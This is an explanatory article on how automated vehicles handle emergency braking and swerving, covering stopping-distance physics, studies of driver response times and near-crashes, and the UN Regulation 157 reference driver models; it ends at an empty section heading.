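# How expert driving judgement is built into autonomous vehicles, and how it is checked

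## What an emergency manoeuvre demands of a driver or a controller

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving while the system is engaged. Most driving is routine, such as keeping to a lane, holding a gap and stopping at lights. An emergency manoeuvre is hard braking or abrupt steering when a gentler correction would no longer prevent a collision, for example because a child has run into the road or a car ahead has spun. A human driver decides what to do on the spot, but engineers settle much of an ADS's response months earlier, either by writing rules or by choosing which recorded driving the software should learn from. In doing so, they often try to capture the judgement of people who drive well.

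### The parts of a driving system

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving, and only these systems count as an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no one to take over, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. For example, SAE describes a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

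Automatic emergency braking, now common on ordinary cars, falls outside these grades because it intervenes briefly and then leaves the driving to the driver. An ADS has to avoid crashes as part of driving, even at Level 3. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it alerts a person to take over, and many emergencies are over within two seconds.

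*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional chain of stages inside an autonomous vehicle. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data, and the software works out where the car is on a map. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. A delay early in the chain leaves less time for every later stage, so if perception detects a pedestrian late, even the best planner has less road in which to avoid them.

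The control policy is the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write it by hand or train it on data. In newer "end-to-end" designs, developers train the whole chain together, from sensor input to driving action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these systems still have recognisable inner stages, which developers train jointly to improve the final plan.

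### How far a car travels before it stops

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. Until the brakes come on, it covers them at full speed. Stopping distance therefore has two parts:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t<sub>r</sub>* the response time and *b* the deceleration. Take 8 m/s² for *b*, which is hard braking on a dry road. The braking part then comes to 12 m. A response time of 1.0 s adds 14 m, for a total of about 26 m, while a response time of 0.2 s adds 3 m, for a total of about 15 m. (Both times are round numbers for illustration; what people really manage is a matter for experiment.)

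If a stalled car is 15 m ahead, the quicker responder stops just short of it, while the slower one has barely begun to brake and hits it at about 48 km/h.

Engineers often express urgency as time to collision (TTC), the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. TTC is easy to compute, but it leaves out how long the car needs to slow down. Suppose two cars are each 2.0 s from a stationary obstacle, one travelling at 50 km/h and the other at 100 km/h. The slower car can wait 1.1 s before braking fully and still stop in time, while the faster one can wait only 0.3 s. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking monitor for an automated test vehicle that uses TTC alongside two other measures. One is time-to-brake, which is the waiting time in the example above. The other is the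 brake threat number, which compares the deceleration needed with the most the brakes can deliver.

### Braking or steering

The car can also steer around an obstacle if there is space to do so. It might have to move 2 m sideways. At a constant sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², that takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.9 s, during which the car travels 12 m at 50 km/h and 25 m at 100 km/h. Braking to a standstill from those speeds takes 12 m and 48 m. Doubling the speed doubles the distance needed to swerve but quadruples the braking distance, so above some speed swerving takes less distance.

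With these numbers, the crossover is at about 51 km/h. If the designer allows only gentle braking, at 4 m/s², it drops to about 26 km/h. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes an analysis by Hattori, Ono and Hosoe in which either braking alone or steering alone would be enough up to 18.6 m/s (67 km/h). In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) derived safe following distances for cars that may brake or swerve. They found that at higher speeds a car with a free lane or shoulder beside it can safely follow more closely than one that can only brake.

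The simple calculation makes the swerve look easier than it is. Like the braking figure beside it, it leaves out response time. It also assumes that the car reaches its full sideways acceleration instantly, and it ends while the car is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s. The driver or controller still has to straighten the car, and if the straightening begins only then, the car drifts another 2 m.

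Tests show that sideways acceleration takes time to build up. In an emergency-steering experiment in *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025), it peaked at around 0.5 s. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) reports that, at 65 km/h, a test car moved sideways markedly later with steering alone than with separate braking of individual wheels, mainly because the steering system lagged. The table shows how such corrections change the distances, but every row still leaves out response time.

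| Manoeuvre | Road used at 50 km/h | Road used at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop at 8 m/s², full force at once | 12 m | 48 m |
| The same, with force building up evenly over 0.5 s | 15 m | 55 m |
| Move 2 m sideways at 5 m/s², full force at once | 12 m | 25 m |
| The same, with force building up evenly over 0.5 s | 16 m | 31 m |
| Move 2 m sideways and end up parallel to the road, full force at once | 18 m | 35 m |

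Swerving is still clearly better than braking at 100 km/h, but at 50 km/h braking is better, and it also keeps the car out of other lanes.

Doing both at full strength is impossible, because braking and steering draw on the same grip. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, give the standard rule, the friction circle:

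$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z$$

*F<sub>x</sub>* is the tyre's force along the car, *F<sub>y</sub>* its force across the car, *F<sub>z</sub>* the load pressing the tyre onto the road, and *μ* the friction coefficient. The simulations use a *μ* of 0.9 in clear weather and 0.6 in rain. For a car treated as a single block, these values allow a combined acceleration of about 8.8 m/s² in the dry and 5.9 m/s² in the rain.

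A car braking at 8 m/s² on the dry road has 3.7 m/s² left for steering. One that steers at 5 m/s² can still brake at 7.3 m/s². The forces combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so braking slightly less hard allows much more steering. The trade-off is much worse in the rain, because the car can't brake at 8 m/s² and steering at 5 m/s² leaves only 3.1 m/s² for braking.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of a T-junction, varying speed, time to collision and road friction. Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases. It also cut the mean remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. The gain is large, but it was measured only in simulation and on one road layout.

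### The judgements a controller has to contain

Physics limits what the car can do. Someone has to decide what it will do within those limits, and an emergency controller needs an answer to each of these questions.

1. Is the hazard real? Sensors produce stray readings, and some real objects are harmless. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over, until a person watching remotely sees that it is an empty bag. Pan and colleagues guard against stray readings by making their monitor wait until an object has stayed in the car's path for a set number of lidar scans. If the object is already close and blocks enough of the path, the monitor brakes at once. Waiting has a price: at ten scans a second, each extra scan costs 1.4 m of road at 50 km/h.

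2. When should the car act? An early response can be mild, but the other road user may yet move clear, in which case the braking was unneeded. A late response rests on better information and may demand all the grip the tyres have.

3. Should it brake or steer? The model in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) checks braking first, and considers steering only if braking would leave too small a margin. The answer can also turn on a guess about somebody else. In a simulation by Chen et al. (2023), in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios*, a car at 25 m/s comes up behind another doing a steady 16.7 m/s, 26 m ahead. Their system puts the minimum safe braking distance at 42.3 m, rules out braking and steers. Yet if the front car simply held its speed, braking at 8 m/s² would use up only 4.3 m of the gap.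 The 42.3 m is close to the 39 m that the rear car would need to stop dead, so the calculation seems to allow for the front car halting abruptly. Drop that allowance and the brakes are enough.

4. How hard? Part of the answer is a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. Low jerk makes for a comfortable ride and gives following drivers more warning. Reaching 8 m/s² over half a second means a jerk of 16 m/s³, and at 50 km/h it adds 3.4 m to the stopping distance compared with instant full braking. A jerk limit that suits everyday driving can be much too strict for an emergency.

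5. What if a collision is unavoidable? For any closing speed there is a distance inside which no braking can prevent the impact, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues note. The controller can still reduce the harm, since halving the impact speed cuts the energy of the crash to a quarter. Arab and colleagues separate reversible losses, such as a minor traffic violation, from irreversible ones, such as injury or damage to property. On that ordering, crossing a solid line to miss a pedestrian is cheap.

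6. How fast should the car approach a place where a hazard may appear? Suppose a parked van could hide a child who might step out 10 m ahead of the car. With braking at 8 m/s² and a 0.2 s response, the car can stop in time from 40 km/h. With a 1.0 s response it must already be down to 25 km/h. Good drivers make this judgement before there is any emergency, and it can spare them the other five.

### Three meanings of "expert"

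Engineers who want to build skilled judgement into a controller speak of "expert" driving, but the meaning of "expert" varies across the literature.

In research on vehicle handling, an expert is a highly trained driver, such as a racing or stunt driver, who can control a car at the limit of its grip. Arab and colleagues refer to evasive manoeuvres inspired by professional drivers. Chandra Shekar and colleagues study the J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses racing to train an artificial driver, on the grounds that a fast lap and an emergency evasion both require split-second manoeuvring at the limits of tyre friction. This kind of skill helps a driver execute a manoeuvre, but is much less useful for judging whether a shape at the kerb is a child or a bag.

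Regulators set a more ordinary standard. The United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving requires performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Such a driver pays attention and drives with care, but is not expected to perform a J-turn. Turning this driver into a testable standard still produces a slightly unrealistic one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the reference driver used by the robotaxi company Waymo, a mathematical model of a human who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The paper acknowledges that no real driver sustains this. The model also gets credit for the best result out of braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a person has to pick one.

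In machine learning, the expert is the source of the demonstrations, the recordings of driving that a learned policy copies. It may be a fleet of ordinary motorists or a computer program. Guan and colleagues list hand-written rules and policies trained by trial and error among the "experts" in use. Another is the "privileged teacher", a program with access to the exact state of a simulated world, which trains a second program that has only camera images. These experts need not be skilled in emergencies, and the motorists may never have faced one while being recorded. When a machine-learning paper reports that a policy drives almost as well as the expert, it may be comparing the policy with a program of a few thousand lines that drives in a simulator.

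## Studying how skilled drivers handle emergencies

Asking good drivers how they handle emergencies reveals only part of their skill, because much of it is tacit, meaning that they have it but can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea well known, observed that people know more than they can tell. Someone who regains control of a skidding car can rarely say when or how far they turned the wheel.

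In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, divided human performance into three levels. Skill-based action, such as holding a car in its lane, is practised and runs without conscious attention. In rule-based action, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored response, such as lifting off the accelerator when a ball rolls into the road. Knowledge-based action is slow reasoning about a situation that fits no stored response. People can describe their reasoning quite well and their rules fairly well, but they can barely describe their skills. An emergency leaves hardly any time for reasoning, so drivers rely mostly on skills and rules, which they are less able to explain to an interviewer.

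Researchers therefore watch drivers as well as talking to them. Each method has its own blind spot.

| Method | What it can show | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, often about one remembered incident | The cues a driver looks for and the reasons for a choice | People reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and can't report timings or forces |
| Test-track trials | Braking and steering with real tyres on a real surface | Drivers expect something to happen, and the obstacle has to be harmless |
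| Simulator trials | Many drivers' responses to exactly the same emergency | There is no danger, the car feels different, and people learn from the first surprise |
| Recordings of racing or professional drivers | How to use nearly all of the available grip | A racing driver knows the track, and no child runs onto it |
| Recordings of everyday driving, including near-crashes | Real surprise with real consequences | Emergencies are rare, and a driver who avoids one early leaves little trace |

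A near-crash here is a recorded event in which only a sudden evasive manoeuvre prevented a collision.

### What experts can tell an interviewer

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about what should guide how an automated vehicle plans a manoeuvre. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, in fields ranging from motion planning to law. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of automated vehicles, not their driving skill. The experts' answers fell into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the rules, fairness, efficiency and comfort.

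The experts also watched a video of an automated vehicle coming up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. It was illegal to cross the double yellow lines into the opposite lane, but that lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to. Only one expert, a legal specialist, said the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the lines and overtake. The experts cited safety both for and against overtaking, since overtaking carries a risk but so does holding up the traffic behind.

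The interviewers asked what the road users would do next, but the experts also gave unprompted opinions about what the vehicle *should* do. These answers don't reliably show how common each opinion is, but they are a useful list of the reasons behind them. A control policy can't settle the cyclist case just by putting safety first, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given delay.

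Developers also ask experts to rate how dangerous a situation is. One such rating concerns controllability, which is how reliably a driver can keep the car safe when an assistance system fails or reaches its limits. An industry code of practice allows developers to assess it by expert review or by a trial with ordinary drivers. In the standard trial, 20 people face the fault, and all of them have to cope for the system to pass. If 15% of drivers couldn't cope, all 20 would succeed only about 4% of the time, so a pass is decent evidence that at least 85% of drivers can.

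*Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske, Farid and Bengler, compared how experts and novices judge critical driving situations. In the same simulator drive, 19 BMW employees who had worked on earlier controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance each faced four critical situations twice. In some, the steering assistance pulled the car to the right on a straight road. In others, a highly automated car warned of an obstacle while the driver was busy with a task on a screen, and oncoming traffic meant the driver could avoid a collision only by braking. After each situation, the driver rated how disturbing it had been.

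The experts' severity ratings were no closer together than those of ordinary drivers, although they should have been if experts see the true severity more clearly. The spread differed significantly between the groups in only one of the eight situations, which can easily happen by chance in eight tests. The experts' typical rating was more severe in all eight, but significantly so in only three, and repeating a situation affected both groups about equally. A small expert panel is therefore no substitute for a larger group of ordinary drivers, at least in this format. Galaske and colleagues think the experts' harsher ratings, if they hold up, could help to weed out bad designs early. They chose their experts purely for past involvement in such assessments, so people with a proven record of accurate ratings might agree more.

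### Why response time is not a constant

About 85 to 95% of drivers respond to a reasonably clear hazard within roughly 1.5 s, and the minimum is about 0.75 s, according to a summary by the researcher Paul Olson quoted by TRL, a British transport research laboratory. In 2000, another researcher, Marc Green, proposed standard times that depend on what the driver expects: 0.7 to 0.75 s for an expected event, 1.25 s for an unexpected one and 1.5 s for a sudden intrusion.

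Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue that no such list can work, because response time depends on how fast the situation is getting worse. They point to a meta-analysis of experiments in which a car ahead brakes. The average response time ranged from 0.5 s to 1.5 s between studies, and 88% of that variation came down to the time gap between the two cars when the leader began to brake. Drivers who were following closely responded sooner. (The 88% applies to the averages of whole studies, and individual drivers within a study vary for many other reasons.)

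Real emergencies follow the same pattern. Markkula, Engström and Lodin (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, heavy trucks and buses. The moment at which drivers started to brake depended strongly on urgency, which the researchers measured by looming, the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead expands in the driver's eye. For a vehicle straight ahead, looming is roughly

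$$\dot{\theta} \approx \frac{W v}{d^2}$$

where *W* is the width of the vehicle, *v* the closing speed and *d* the distance. Take a car 1.8 m wide and a closing speed of 5 m/s. At 30 m the looming is 0.01 radians per second, and at 13 m it is about 0.05. The distance has roughly halved and the signal has grown fivefold, so a closing gap is hard to notice at first and then suddenly obvious.

### When the clock starts

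A researcher measuring response time has to decide when the hazard began. In a laboratory, it begins when the experimenter switches on a light. On the road, a car approaching from a side street may be in plain view for several seconds before it is clear that the driver won't give way. Brake lights don't reliably mark the start either, because a driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake.

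Engström and colleagues at Waymo measure a driver's response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Their procedure for recordings of rear-end conflicts is as follows.

1. The researchers write down the normal expectation, for instance that the car ahead will carry on at the same speed.
2. Annotators mark *T*<sub>1</sub>, the first visible sign against it, such as brake lights coming on with an empty road ahead.
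3. They mark *T*<sub>2</sub>, when the evidence has become conclusive. For a car ahead, this is when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second.
4. They mark the start of the braking or steering response, and fit a straight line that predicts the response time from the time the evidence took to build up:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

If the car ahead brakes hard, looming increases quickly, *T*<sub>2</sub> comes soon after *T*<sub>1</sub>, and the line predicts a fast response. The theory behind the line is evidence accumulation, in which surprising observations add up in the driver's mind until they reach a threshold and the driver acts. A driver or controller with a low threshold reacts fast but sometimes brakes unnecessarily, while one with a high threshold may respond too late.

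The recordings came from SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 Americans drove instrumented cars in their daily lives. Engström and colleagues had a small sample of 36 events with a braking car ahead, and their method depends a good deal on judgement. They call the 0.05 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it partly because it fitted the data well and partly because a higher value would have excluded some events. Two annotators worked in parallel and discussed a case only if their marks were at least 0.3 s apart, a wide margin when the whole response may take about a second. The fitted line also predicts only when a driver acts, not whether they brake or steer.

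A computer can take over some of the annotators' work. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, used a machine-learned model that forecasts where each road user will be, and compared each forecast with what happened. One of their measures is surprisal:

$$S = -\log P(x)$$

The score is −log *P(x)*, where *P(x)* is the forecast probability of the observed event. With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of one half scores 0.7 and one with a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6. The researchers tried this and three other measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly partway through a right turn.

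The new measures were demonstrated on two hand-picked events, which is not enough to test them. They also still depend on human judgement. With one of them, comparing against an older forecast made the surprise peak higher and start earlier, so whoever chooses the forecast's age also affects when timing starts.

### Braking, steering and using the grip

Older research often found that drivers brake even when steering would have served them better. This can make the outcome worse at high speed, where swerving takes less road than stopping. But people who judge that a driver should have steered usually already know how the event ended.

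In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 drivers in a simulator where an oncoming car steered unexpectedly towards their lane. Each driver faced one of three versions. When the oncoming car cut across at a steep angle, most drivers escaped by steering towards the lane it had left. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically passed it on the shoulder side. At an angle in between, the car headed straight for them, and 19 of 22 drivers collided.

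The time to collision was the same in all three versions when the other car began to turn, so urgency can't explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about where the oncoming car would go next. In hindsight, swerving into the opposite lane would usually have worked, but at the time the oncoming driver might well have corrected the mistake and steered back into that lane, and the swerve would then have caused a head-on crash. Anyone who labels recorded manoeuvres as good or bad, whether for a rulebook or as training data, needs to ask what the driver could have known at that moment.

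Mercedes-Benz introduced brake assist in 1996, after simulator trials in which most drivers hit the pedal quickly in an emergency but didn't press it hard enough. The system treats a very fast pedal movement as a sign of an emergency and applies full braking pressure itself. Pedal force is hard to measure realistically in a simulator, because the driver can't feel the full deceleration, but the effect of braking too gently is easy to calculate. From 50 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² lengthens the stop from 12 m to 19 m, which is about as much extra distance as reacting half a second late would add. The car is still doing about 31 km/h at the point where harder braking would have stopped it.

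Drivers trained in vehicle handling use more of the tyres' grip. A racing driver brakes close to the tyres' limit, then eases off the brake as the steering builds up, which keeps the combined braking and cornering force near the edge of the friction circle. Developers can copy this technique quite directly because it is a relation between measurable forces. They should be more careful about using trained drivers as test subjects. Galaske and colleagues note that controllability experts have often had advanced handling training and are therefore less likely to fail a test, so a panel of them could make a dangerous fault look manageable.

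### A model of the whole manoeuvre

Most models of emergency driving deal with one piece of it, such as the response time. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a simulated driver that notices the hazard, picks a manoeuvre and carries it out. They first released the work in 2025. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means staying in lane at a steady speed and not hitting anything. The simulation repeats these steps many times:

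1. It estimates the distance and speed of the other vehicle from the size of its image and from looming. Looming below a set threshold has no effect, as with a human eye.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, with more weight on those that follow the rules of the road.
3. It scores the current plan against those paths. A likely collision costs most, while harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane also count against a plan.
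4. It adds the score to a running total of evidence that the plan is failing. Below a threshold, the plan stands.
5. Once the total reaches the threshold, it tries out a limited number of new plans and adopts the one with the lowest "expected free energy", a quantity that combines the costs in step 3 with the value of gaining information.

In one run, both cars were travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 s apart, when the lead car braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough evidence, and 0.2 s to move its foot to the brake. The total of 1.4 s depended on the situation, and a different gap would have changed it.

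Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations: the braking car ahead and the oncoming car from the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. For the braking car, they used the meta-analysis of response times and real-world data on how hard drivers brake. In the oncoming-car situation, the simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs at the middle angle, compared with 86% of the human drivers. It matched the typical response times well, but at the shallow angle it generally steered at least half a second later than the human drivers. Its response times also varied less, as expected when one set of parameters represents many different people.

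The third situation is a better test of the model because its data weren't used for tuning. In a Canadian simulator experiment, a car turned right on red into the path of drivers who had a green light. With the same parameters as before, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the human ones, and it crashed often in the version where people crashed often. The comparison used only each person's first emergency, 26 for each version, because people's response times and crash rates changed once they started to expect trouble. The result is impressive, but the researchers had programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each situation, so the model didn't have to determine by itself who should give way.

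They also removed parts of the model to see what each one did. When the simulated driver could consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82% to 52%. An automated driving system can have that improvement, and it also avoids the delay of moving a foot to the brake. Without the accumulation of evidence, the simulated driver reacted at once, which prevented every crash at the Canadian junction. But when the oncoming car came only partly into its lane, it braked to a standstill before it was clear which way to steer, so it couldn't move aside and crashed in most of those runs. Some of the delay in human responses is a limitation that engineers should leave out, but some of it gives time to gather information that a controller also needs.

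### Drivers who never had to brake hard

A serious problem with learning from near-crashes is that researchers usually find them by searching recordings for harsh braking or swerving, which may miss the best drivers because they saw the hazard coming and slowed down gently. In video-based hazard perception tests, experienced drivers generally spot developing dangers sooner than novices. Two of the recommendations in the interviews by Suryana and colleagues also involved anticipating hazards, by keeping extra space when something blocks the view and by acting early even if the pedestrian or cyclist may never appear.

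Anticipating hazards can shorten stopping distance considerably. For a driver who takes 1.0 s to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², easing off from 50 to 40 km/h before a blind junction shortens the stopping distance by 7 m. To achieve the same reduction at 50 km/h by reacting faster, the driver would have to respond in about half the time. However, a search of driving recordings for harsh braking would miss this kind of early slowing.

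Response times can make skilled drivers look bad. Drivers who keep a long gap respond later when the car ahead brakes, because the situation develops more slowly for them. Ranking drivers by response time alone would therefore tend to favour those who follow too closely.

Engström and colleagues were aware of the selection problem. They kept only events in which the driver had to brake harder than usual from the outset, partly to exclude harmless situations that became dangerous because the driver was looking away. This filter is sensible for studying how attentive people respond to a surprise, but the data still leave out drivers who were never surprised. Near-crash data are therefore a poor guide to how fast to approach a blind junction or how much of a gap to leave.

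Harsh braking is also an unreliable sign of bad driving. In *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024) replayed three simulator drives through Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and compared the driver's speed with the speed the program would have set. In one drive, the driver braked late for two buses in plain view, and the program would have slowed much earlier. When a bus came out from behind a high wall, driver and program slowed at about the same time. The comparison therefore separated careless braking from necessary braking, although only in three staged drives, all driven by one of the researchers. It would be worse at recognising anticipation, because Openpilot didn't slow for the wall, so a driver who did would have appeared to be going too slowly.

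A better remedy is to select recordings by the situation instead of the driver's reaction. Researchers could collect every approach to a blind junction, including the uneventful ones, and compare drivers' speeds. They could also use the surprise measures of Dinparastdjadid and colleagues to find moments when another road user did something unexpected, then look at how everyone nearby coped, including those who hardly needed to brake. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, Johnson, Engström and Victor propose a measure that doesn't require an incident. They calculate whether a driver has a collision-free way out at each moment, given what the driver can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. A driver who always keeps a way out would score well even on an uneventful trip.

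These methods require the positions of surrounding road users, which SHRP2's forward video and basic motion sensors don't record precisely. Vehicles like Waymo's record these positions precisely, along with how the human drivers around them behave.

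## Choosing the human driver the vehicle must match

Studies show that real drivers vary in how quickly they respond and how hard they brake, but an approval test needs a single standard. In law, that standard is a "competent and careful" driver. Engineers turn this phrase into a reference driver, a model of a human that they run through the same simulated emergencies as the automated system. Each value in the model affects how well the vehicle must perform.

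UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems for motorways, contains two reference driver models. In *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Olleja (2026) reports knowing of no other reference driver in a regulation, at least in Europe. UNECE, the UN body that publishes the regulation, applies the models to three situations. In a cut-in, another car suddenly merges in front. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes suddenly.

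Developers simulate many versions of each situation, with different speeds, gaps and sideways movements. If the reference driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. If the reference driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, although UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some of these as well. The slower the reference driver is to react, the more collisions count as unpreventable.

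### A driver built from thresholds

The regulation's "performance model 1" is a set of fixed thresholds, so "threshold model" is a handier name. In a cut-in it works like this:

1. The other car can drift up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without any response. This is the "wandering zone", meant to cover normal lane keeping.
2. Once the car leaves the zone, the simulated driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk.
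3. Another 0.75 s pass before braking can begin.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 s.
5. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s², a jerk of about 12.65 m/s³. The regulation allows 8.3 m/s² once the other car is fully in front.

The driver never steers. When a car ahead brakes, the 0.4 s starts once its deceleration passes 5 m/s².

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, so its side is 0.85 m from the lane line. When it has left the wandering zone, 0.475 m remains. The simulated driver then needs 1.15 s before braking. A car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s covers 0.575 m in that time, so it is 0.1 m over the line when braking may start. At 1.5 m/s it covers 1.725 m and is 1.25 m over the line. If the simulated driver's car is also 1.8 m wide and in the middle of its lane, the other car is by then 0.4 m into the simulated driver's path.

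The fixed delay also determines which crashes count as preventable. Suppose a car cuts in fast enough to block the path, at a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h). The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the simulated driver brakes, and by another 9.5 m before it matches the other car's speed. If the gap is less than 21 m when the other car leaves the wandering zone, the simulated driver crashes, and the automated system is allowed to crash too.

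### A driver who brakes in proportion

The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can start braking gently long before a collision is close. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of just yes or no. For a cut-in, the steps are as follows.

1. The model checks whether the other car would reach its path before it could get completely past:

$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{v_{\text{lat}}} < \frac{d + L_1 + L_2}{v_1 - v_2} + 0.1$$

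The left side contains the sideways gap and the other car's sideways speed. On the right side, *d* is the gap along the road, *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the two cars, and *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the speeds of the model's car and the other car. If the condition holds, the model goes on to step 2.

2. It works out how much room it would need if the other car braked hard, at 7 m/s². There are two answers, one for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and one for the model's maximum of 6 m/s²:

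$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_1\tau + \frac{v_1^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{v_2^2}{2 \times 7} + 2 \qquad d_{\text{unsafe}} = v_1\tau + \frac{v_1^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{v_2^2}{2 \times 7}$$

The response time *τ* is 0.75 s, and the 2 m is the space left when both cars have stopped. A "proactive" score rises from 0 to 1 as the actual gap minus 2 m shrinks from the safe distance to the unsafe distance.

3. It repeats the calculation on the assumption that the other car holds its speed. This gives a "critical" score, which rises above 0 only when comfortable braking would no longer prevent a collision.

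4. If the critical score is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive score. Otherwise it brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score, up to 6 m/s². Braking starts after 0.75 s and builds up at the same jerk as in the threshold model.

The table applies both models to a car travelling at 90 km/h when another car, travelling at 54 km/h, moves in front of it from the next lane. Each row assumes that no braking has begun, that the condition in step 1 holds and, for the threshold model, that the 1.15 s has passed.

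| Gap | Time to collision | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 9 s | no braking | no braking |
| 70 m | 7 s | no braking | 2.1 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 s | no braking | 4.0 m/s² |
| 18 m | 1.8 s | 7.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 7.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The Fuzzy Safety Model resembles a driver who anticipates danger and eases off, which the threshold model can't do. The fuzzy model's weakness is that its first step has no wandering zone. With cars 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long in 3.5 m lanes, a sideways drift of 0.22 m/s at a distance of 70 m is enough to start the braking. Drivers who are only keeping their lane sometimes drift that fast. In the driving data Olleja describes, cars that weren't changing lanes moved sideways faster than 0.17 m/s for 10% of the time.

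### Where the numbers came from

The regulation gives no sources or reasons for its values, such as the 0.375 m wandering zone or the 2 s TTC at which danger begins. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some background to the threshold model, but accounts of the underlying data differ. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) write in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that trained drivers took part in emergency-braking experiments to set the parameters. Olleja writes that the data seem to come from a small sample of drivers in a Japanese simulator, with no direct link to competence or care.

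Each account could be true of a different parameter. The model's braking of 7.6 m/s² looks like a trained driver's, since Olleja cites a study in which ordinary drivers averaged close to 5 m/s² in emergency braking. The 1.15 s delay is ordinary by comparison. This mixture makes it hard to say which kind of driver the model represents.

The regulation also gives no reason for the Fuzzy Safety Model's values of 4, 6 and 7 m/s² or its 2 m of final clearance. The model's 0.75 s response time and jerk are identical to values in the threshold model, so the designers probably carried them over. If so, the two models aren't independent estimates of what a good driver does, and an error in the shared values would affect both.

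### Both models against 38 real near-crashes

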